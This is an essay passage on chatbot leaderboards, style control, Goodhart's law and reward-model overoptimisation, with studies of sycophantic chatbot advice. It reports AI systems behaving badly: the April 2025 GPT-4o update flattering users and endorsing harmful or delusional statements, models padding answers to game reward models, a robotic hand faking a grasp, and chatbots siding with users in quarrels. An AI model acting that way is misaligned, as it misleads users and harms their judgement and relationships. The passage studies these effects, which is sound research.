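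The largest changes in rank from style control on Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026 were the rise of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and the fall of Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The corrected order looks more plausible to someone who expects GPT-5.3 to lead, as the corrected order of 2024 did to admirers of Claude. Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't check whether that expectation was right, because neither model was in the Epoch comparison.

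Some of their other results suggest bias. When people voted after one exchange, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with only 7% among people who had continued the conversation. Voters who have seen more of what a model can do may rely less on how its answer looks. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions.

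Other results suggest that formatting can be useful. Code blocks, which set program code apart from the surrounding text, had almost no effect on votes overall, but they were associated with 13% higher odds of winning in requests for code and 6% lower odds in writing tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keywords and call this analysis exploratory, but the pattern fits voters liking code blocks where they are useful. A style correction that gives code blocks the same weight in all requests would miss this difference.

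Length also mattered much more in battles between shorter answers, where one standard deviation more length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. This difference makes more sense if short answers often leave out something the user needs than if voters simply like length, though voters may also stop noticing extra length after a few hundred words.

Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people to compare the chatbots blind. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The median answer of the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-controlled score rose from 207 points behind NVIDIA's own version of the model to 35 behind. At equal style, its expected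 share of votes against NVIDIA's version rose from 23% to 45%.

Extra length alone should not have raised a score that already discounts length. The longer answers may have contained more of what voters wanted, or a single weight for length may understate how much people dislike replies of two or three sentences. The agent may also have improved the chatbot in ways unrelated to length.

The choice of score changes how NVIDIA's version compares with the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra. With style control, the two were nearly level in the second round, at 1,061 and 1,054 points. But when Huang and colleagues had them compete directly in 65 battles, NVIDIA's version won 39 and the Astra-trained one won 18. The style-controlled scores are a fair summary only if NVIDIA's version won more often because its answers were longer or more heavily formatted, and the extra length or formatting did not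 make them better.

### Changing the style at random

The most direct way to separate these possibilities is to vary the style at random while keeping the content fixed. In 2024, LMSYS wrote that it looked forward to running such randomized trials for length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues still recommended that arenas run them.

The experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji come close to isolating style, but neither kept the content fixed. In the first, the authoritative answers contained somewhat more factual errors. In the second, halving the answers removed detail as well as words.

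Formatting is easier to isolate. An arena could take ordinary battles and, in half of them, strip the bold and headings from one answer without changing any words. In Compar:IA's votes, one standard deviation more bold is associated with 19% higher odds of winning when the formula includes only formatting, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. If removing the bold brought that back to 50%, about four thousand votes would usually be enough to detect the change, a tiny number for Arena.

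If removing the bold hardly changed the votes, the regression must have credited bold with the effect of something else that came with it, perhaps a clearer answer, and subtracting it would be a mistake. If the votes changed by as much as the regression predicts, bold would be affecting voters directly, but that alone wouldn't make it a bias, because bold may help people find the main point. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning from teaching materials on average. The meta-analysis didn't cover people choosing between two answers, so it shows only that such cues can be useful.

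The experiment therefore needs a second measurement. After voting, some participants could, for instance, answer questions about the text, follow the recipe or look for a false statement planted in it. If the bold version won more votes and its readers also understood more, the formatting would be part of what made the answer helpful. If it won more votes while its readers understood no more, or missed more of the false statements, subtracting the effect would be right for a ranking of how well models inform people. The extra votes would still count in a ranking of which answers people enjoy.

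Length is harder to vary on its own because extra words usually bring extra content. A researcher could have specialists mark the sentences in an answer that add nothing, then randomly show voters the answer with or without those sentences. If the padded versions won more votes, the difference would measure a bias towards padding, which she could subtract. She would still have no reason to subtract the effect of a worked example or a warning about side effects.

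### Condolences and poems

This experiment assumes that a researcher can change an answer's style without changing its substance. For the question about 91, she can list the claims in each answer (91 isn't prime, and it equals 7 × 13) and check that both versions make them. If both make the same claims, they have the same substance.

A condolence letter has some substance in this sense. It should name the right person, and it may recall something she did or offer to collect the children from school. A voter who prefers the letter with a real memory in it is responding to its content. But many good letters make nearly the same claims, that the writer is sorry and that the dead person mattered, and differ mainly in how gently or plainly they say so. A summary of those claims would give little comfort, so subtracting tone from the votes on two such letters removes much of what the letters were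 for.

The available labels don't fit grief well either. LMArena's "positive" label covers friendly and slightly cheerful replies, "neutral" covers calm and factual ones, and "negative" covers critical or frustrated ones. A sad, tender letter fits none of these, so the classifier would have to mislabel it.

Style is even harder to subtract from a poem. The critic Cleanth Brooks argued in *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947) that a poem's meaning can't be separated from its form, and called the belief that a prose summary captures it "the heresy of paraphrase". Even someone who thinks Brooks overstated the point would not expect prose summaries of two sonnets to show which sonnet is better. The list of features that researchers call style has grown from layout to include tone, specificity and variety of vocabulary. For a poem, a longer list would soon include rhythm, imagery and choice of words,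 and readers would learn little about the poem from a score with all of those subtracted.

Arena's default correction is much narrower, since it covers only length and layout. Layout can usually be separated even from a letter, but a single weight for all requests can still misjudge its effect. Across all Arena votes, bullet points slightly improve an answer's chances, so the formula treats them as a small unfair advantage. In a letter to a widow, they would probably put people off. If a plain letter beats a bulleted one, the formula gives the plain letter's author extra credit for overcoming a disadvantage it didn't have. Creative writing made up only about 12% of new requests in the mid-2025 data described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, compared with 26% for coding, so other kinds of request largely determine the weights. Arena could estimate separate weights for letters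 and test the effect of bullet points by removing them at random, but it couldn't test wording that way because removing the words would remove the letter itself.

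## What Goodhart's law can mean when the target is a preference

Arena applies style control after people have voted, but developers can build models before the vote that people are more likely to choose. The usual warning against this is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

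Goodhart's law seems to need a measure that is separate from the target. Drilling children in reciting an optician's letter chart ruins it as a test of eyesight, because they can then recite letters they can't see. But if a good condolence letter is one that people approve of, a developer who raises approval has raised quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Someone who equates quality with approval can reply that approval is the goal here, so there is no such relationship to collapse.

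But developers rarely optimise approval itself. They train a chatbot against a reward model, which only predicts what raters will choose. Raters' choices express immediate approval, which can differ from considered approval, and either can differ from the outcome. Equating quality with approval removes only some of these gaps.

| Gap | Example | Who has to call it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Between the reward model's score and immediate approval | A rambling answer gets a high score, and people dislike it | Everyone |
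| Between immediate and considered approval | The woman who joked about her sister's job likes the soothing reply at night and regrets it on Sunday | Anyone who counts only informed and reflective approval |
| Between considered approval and outcome | She is still glad of the probing question, although it led to six months of silence | Anyone who judges a reply by its effects |

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

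Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart. Each has a counterpart in chatbots.

- In the regressional kind, a developer who picks the answers with the highest scores also picks the ones that scored highly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this with an inexact measure.
- In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes answers into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may be better up to a page, but a reward model that learned from such answers may go on rewarding length at ten pages.
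- In the causal kind, someone raises the measure without touching what normally raises it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- In the adversarial kind, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

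The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair, because a score can be high by luck without any regularity collapsing or anyone changing their behaviour. The regressional kind is still a useful place to start, because it produces a loss even for someone who counts style as part of quality, and the size of that loss is easy to calculate.

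### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Suppose that a person's immediate approval of an answer is the sum of the answer's substance, the agreeableness of its style, and momentary noise such as the rater's mood. These parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. Approval then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If a chatbot writes 16 answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest approval, that answer will score about 3.53 on average.

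In this set-up, each part contributes to the winning score in proportion to its variance. Noise supplies half of the 3.53, and style and substance supply a quarter each. The answer's substance is therefore about 0.88, and the rater's lasting liking for it, which is substance plus style, is about 1.77.

The score overstates the gain fourfold if only substance counts as quality, and twofold if style counts too. If the vote itself is the quality, including the effect of the rater's mood, the score doesn't overstate the gain at all. But the developer wants to know how people will like the chatbot after its release, and the same rater reading the winning answer on another day would like it by only about 1.77 on average.

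The developer could also ask several people to rate each answer and average their verdicts.

| Raters per answer | Measured approval of the winner | Lasting liking | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 2.23 | 1.12 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Adding raters closes the gap between measured approval and lasting liking, because their moods average out. But it can't raise the winner's average substance above 1.25, because everyone in the example has the same taste for the style. If the developer could choose by substance directly, that average would be 1.77.

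The winner is still better than a typical answer on every definition, and choosing among 1,000 answers instead of 16 would raise its substance further, to about 1.62. Optimisation does harm only if something else goes wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) identifies one possibility, that large errors are too common. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

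For example, suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that makes a reward model greatly overrate it. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, there is less than a 2% chance that the set includes such an answer. With 5,000 answers, the set will almost certainly include one, and the developer will pick it.

### Models that stand in for the rater

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how researchers trained a language model to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. At first people liked the summaries more, but as training went on, the reward model's predictions kept rising while people's preferences fell, until the two were negatively correlated. Someone who equates quality with approval must also recognise this as a failure, but it doesn't count against that view, because human judges exposed it.

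Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely, but without people, because collecting enough human votes would have cost too much. They used a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with six billion parameters, as their "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they had each smaller model choose the best of n answers and checked how the gold model scored the winners. The results followed a simple curve:

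R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The term d measures how far the selection moves the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. It equals the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.35 for 16 answers and 3.16 for 60,000. The α term produces the early gains, and the β term offsets them as d grows.

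If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.90 when choosing among 16 answers, peaks at 1.00 with about 148, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, even though the smaller model's score for the winner keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally allowed higher gains.

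Luck of the kind in the example with 16 answers can't explain the gold score's fall, because in that example the gain always grows. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to the extremal kind of Goodhart effect, in which the chosen answers stop resembling those the reward model learned from. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

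The gold standard was itself a model of preferences, so the curve shows how one prediction of approval diverges from another. It could turn down without any person judging the outputs. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between what raters choose and what they actually want. They cited a robotic hand that had learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Raters approved of what they saw, but they would presumably have changed their minds if they had seen the hand from another angle.

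### What later studies added

Developers can skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality with this approach. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent this and may have made it worse. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers to be better, so it again used a model's judgments in place of people's.

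Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the reward model becomes inaccurate because, as training proceeds, the chatbot writes answers unlike those that people compared. They propose giving more weight to the old comparisons most relevant to the chatbot's current answers, without collecting new ones.

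Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much further a developer can usefully optimise after collecting more comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used these to select from up to 8,192 answers. The largest gain each smaller model could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

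The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest reward models, the plain logarithm fitted nearly as well as the square root of the logarithm, and slightly better when the labels contained random errors. Without those errors, the R² values were 0.990 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Aouad and colleagues leave testing the rule with human preferences to future work.

Developers can use these results to decide when to stop trusting a reward model. The results are little help in deciding whether approval is a good target, because each study used another model's judgments as the standard. The disputes over Arena and ChatGPT in 2025 involved real users.

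### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and claimed, in a passage Willison quoted, that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta's materials described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

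In a statement that Willison also quoted, LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to tighten its policy and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers in those battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

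Meta had some defence. heise online pointed out in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta hadn't said that the result didn't apply to the version people could download.

The voters read the experimental version's answers and chose them, and they weren't mistaken about what they liked. It was an error to use those votes to judge a different model, and it would have been one even if the voters were perfect judges of quality.

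If quality means winning votes, another part of the story is odd, because Meta kept its better model back. One explanation is that the chatty style wins a single comparison but becomes tiresome in daily use, as Hume thought florid writing did. Immediate and considered approval would then differ, but voters couldn't have revealed the difference because they saw the model for one conversation at a time.

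### Twenty-seven private versions

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best one is doing best-of-n selection, with Arena's voters in place of the reward model. The published score is then inflated because it includes the luck that helped that version score highest.

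To measure the luck, they submitted two copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the two scores were statistically indistinguishable because their margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the higher score still gains from luck.

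With margins like those, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which implies a 53% chance of beating a copy with an accurate score. Singh and colleagues had simulated larger gains, reporting about 100 points from ten versions in their summary but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was 11 points. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

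Collecting fresh votes removes only the luck from a score. In the example with 16 answers, measured approval would fall from 3.53 to 1.77 once the noise was gone, and half of that would still be style. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to explain by luck. LMArena says that helping a developer find its best version is good. Whether the version that scored 1097 was the best depends on whether voters' taste is part of quality.

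Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train a model to suit Arena. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, in which Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the peculiarities of Arena without becoming better in general.

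LMArena objected that GPT-4o, not people, had judged the ArenaHard answers. The MMLU scores also barely moved, and few people would expect practice on chat requests to improve a knowledge test. A model that learns to handle what Arena's users ask may serve those users better but help others less, since Arena's users are an unusual group. Singh and colleagues report that among 33,000 requests Arena released, dozens were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

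In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address how developers could choose among private scores. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a developer had tested and what the others had scored. Readers could then discount the luck in a winning score, but they still could not tell how much of the rest was due to style.

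### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail what the company did. The updated model flattered people, went along with their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

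OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how ChatGPT uses memory of earlier conversations and how fresh the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

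OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before its release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk. The company gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

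By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement.

OpenAI's testers were closer than its users to Hume's good critics, since they had practice and had compared many models. Someone who counts only approval given under the right conditions can say that OpenAI counted the wrong people's approval. But in hindsight the testers seem wiser than the evidence shows. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and some worried mainly about a change of tone, which people often dislike simply because it is a change.

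It is harder to say whether users' approval failed. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This explanation assumes a gap between immediate and considered approval, and it would be correct if the people who liked the model in the trial came to dislike it. But the complaints may have come from other people. In that case, the trial group and the clicks were poor proxies for what users in general thought, and nobody had to change their mind about the model.

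Another possibility is that most users still liked the update, and OpenAI withdrew it because it broke the company's own rules for ChatGPT's behavior, which discourage sycophancy. In that case, approval would have correctly measured what users liked, and OpenAI would have overruled their preference.

OpenAI published no figures that would separate these explanations. To get them, it would have needed to ask the trial participants again some weeks later and find out what they had done with the model's advice. Researchers have since run experiments that measure both the effects of sycophantic advice and people's approval of it.

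## Whether approved advice is accurate and does people good

To find out whether approved advice is correct and helps the people who follow it, researchers have to measure something besides approval, such as how accurately a chatbot answers questions, what people intend to do after reading a reply, or whether they later regret acting on it. Several teams did this in 2026, often with advice on personal conflicts, where a chatbot can easily please someone by taking their side.

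### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. The comparison used 3,027 open requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another language model judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or was planning to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

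That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over the three collections (48, 51 and 47). For the requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so no model could score lower than people. The researchers report that the result held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead of the forum's. The rates also leave out replies that did not clearly affirm or reject the user's action. The typical model took a clear position on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% covers fewer than a third of its replies.

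### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum, on the side that voters had judged wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In one of these two experiments, the researchers also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and in the other they told half the participants that a person had written it. In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour.

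The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after affirming replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, author varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
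| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who received affirmation felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing how they behaved. The drop in willingness was modest (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75 points). Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who received affirmation.

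The people who became less willing to apologise still rated the affirming chatbot as better, and their trust in it was a little under half a point higher. Cheng and colleagues say that users "prefer" sycophantic AI, but each participant saw only one kind of reply, so they rated replies and did not choose between them.

Making the replies warmer had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. They were responding to whose side the reply took, and controlling for style would not remove that effect from a model's score. Participants rated a reply more highly when they believed a person had written it, but affirmation affected their judgement about as much when they believed an AI had. Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot may therefore not protect Arena voters much.

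Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation. Disapproving replies may have lowered people's confidence as much as affirming ones raised it. The researchers reported that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and the chatbot took whichever side the researchers had assigned to it. Participants who became surer of themselves might therefore have been right, and those who became less sure might have been too hard on themselves.

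### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that included Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They made it by having a second language model remove validating language from GPT-4o's replies. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery was most likely to do harm there.

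At the end, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The gap is a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic group also had a smaller gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for personal advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot.

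Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. Of their four main measures, only willingness to ask the chatbot for advice differed detectably between the groups. The other three were how well people felt understood by others, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. Sycophancy also didn't reduce the time people spent with others or change their emotional well-being. The title's claim about effort comes from a separate experiment, in which people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

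Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They even felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Unlike the florid writing that Hume described, its agreement didn't grow tiresome in that time. But each rating covered only the conversation that had just ended, so nobody reassessed advice from the week before.

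In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the effects of a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot after a single conversation about a conflict. People who talked to the sycophantic one didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result strengthens the suspicion that disapproval produced part of the earlier effect.

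Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels and in random order, and pick the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

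### Standing by a correct answer

Quarrels rarely have a verifiable right answer, but a researcher can check whether a chatbot sticks to a fact. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They told the objective version to be respectful, put accuracy before agreement, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and disagree gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to agree even when the facts contradicted the user. The default version received no such instructions.

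They then ran the four versions on existing benchmarks. The table gives percentages.

| Version | Correct on MMLU-Pro, without pressure | Correct on TruthfulQA, after pressure | Told both sides of a conflict they weren't at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | 19.4 |
| Default | 54.3 | 59.6 | 24.6 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | 62.7 |

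All four versions of the model did about equally well on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Their results differed widely on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, when the researchers added repeated messages arguing for a different answer. The instructions therefore affected whether the model kept its correct answers when challenged more than they affected its general knowledge.

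The last column shows a way to check advice about conflicts without deciding who was right. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side, and counted how often a version told both parties that they weren't at fault. Sometimes neither party is at fault, which may be why even the objective version told both so in a fifth of cases. But a user can learn very little about her own conduct from a chatbot that would have told the other party the same thing.

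Naveed and Fain measured approval by having 200 people discuss three policy proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, after adjustment for other differences. They also rated it less respectful and less satisfying than either sycophantic version.

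But neither sycophantic version received significantly more approval than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default was already very agreeable, since on one benchmark it adopted the user's stated view 72% of the time. The scale may also have left little room for higher scores, because people already gave the default an average of 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction. Either way, making this model more flattering would apparently reduce its accuracy without increasing approval.

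The "gap" in the title is between results from different tasks. The participants never saw the benchmark questions, and the proposals they discussed have no correct answers. They therefore marked a chatbot down for the way it discussed a matter of opinion, not for sticking to a fact. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its readiness to agree. Users might accept the same disagreements from a warmer chatbot.

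People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default, although the overall test of this difference was inconclusive. A drop in confidence is hard to classify as good or bad. Someone who becomes less sure about a four-day week after hearing the objections may have learned something, and may still give the conversation a low rating. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions.

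Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails, one complaining about being sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then revise them using feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback. Writers improved by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. People who used the objective version added about 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words didn't measurably improve the emails. For a task this simple, users may be no worse off with an agreeable assistant.

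### When people act on the advice

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real use. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it might leave users with false beliefs, lead them to hand moral judgements over to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them, such as what to text a partner. Severe cases were rare. The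 most common severe type, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential of some type.

To see whether users approved, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers could not know how the same users would have rated a different reply. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the parts that carried no risk.

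The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had apparently acted against their own values, or made moral judgements that weren't really theirs, gave a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then come back to say that it didn't sound like them and that they should have trusted their own intuition.

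The design can't establish that approval falls once people see the results of the advice, because the low and high ratings came from different conversations and nobody rated the same advice twice. The researchers also used expressions of regret to decide whether harm had occurred, and people who complain that a chatbot made them send a stupid message will tend to press thumbs-down. The group would exclude users who sent a message the chatbot suggested and were pleased with the result, and those who regretted it but never returned to say so.

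Users who had adopted a false belief still gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In the December conversations, some had ended relationships or confronted people they took for conspirators after Claude had supported their theories. Most still believed the theories. Regret is therefore a poor indicator of this kind of harm, because people can regret acting on a false belief only after they discover it was false.

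Developers don't have to train models to follow users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests likely to provoke disempowering replies, then used the reward model to choose among them. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, so the reward model didn't share the tilt in the thumbs data but didn't correct the problem either.

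### Whose values the outcomes carry

People who equate quality with approval can object that "willingness to apologise" is good only when someone owes an apology. A man whose brother has bullied him for years may be better off feeling in the right and staying away, and if so, a disapproving chatbot would harm him. If they are right, Cheng and colleagues have shown that researchers and the people using chatbots approve of different things, but not that approval diverges from quality.

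The objection is fair for the live chats, where nobody judged the quarrels. It is weaker for the imagined quarrels, because Reddit voters had judged the participants' side to be in the wrong. Those verdicts are also preference votes, cast by strangers who read only one party's account. Someone who trusts a majority of Arena voters over researchers therefore needs a reason to dismiss a majority of Reddit voters. One possible reason is that only the person living with the consequences should have a say.

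Cheng and colleagues found, in an analysis they call exploratory, that affirming replies were less likely to mention how things might look to the other person. Someone could object to the advice for this reason whether or not she thinks people should generally apologize or make peace. The woman who joked about her sister's job may decide that she owes no apology, but she would decide with less information if nobody had raised the question of how her sister saw it.

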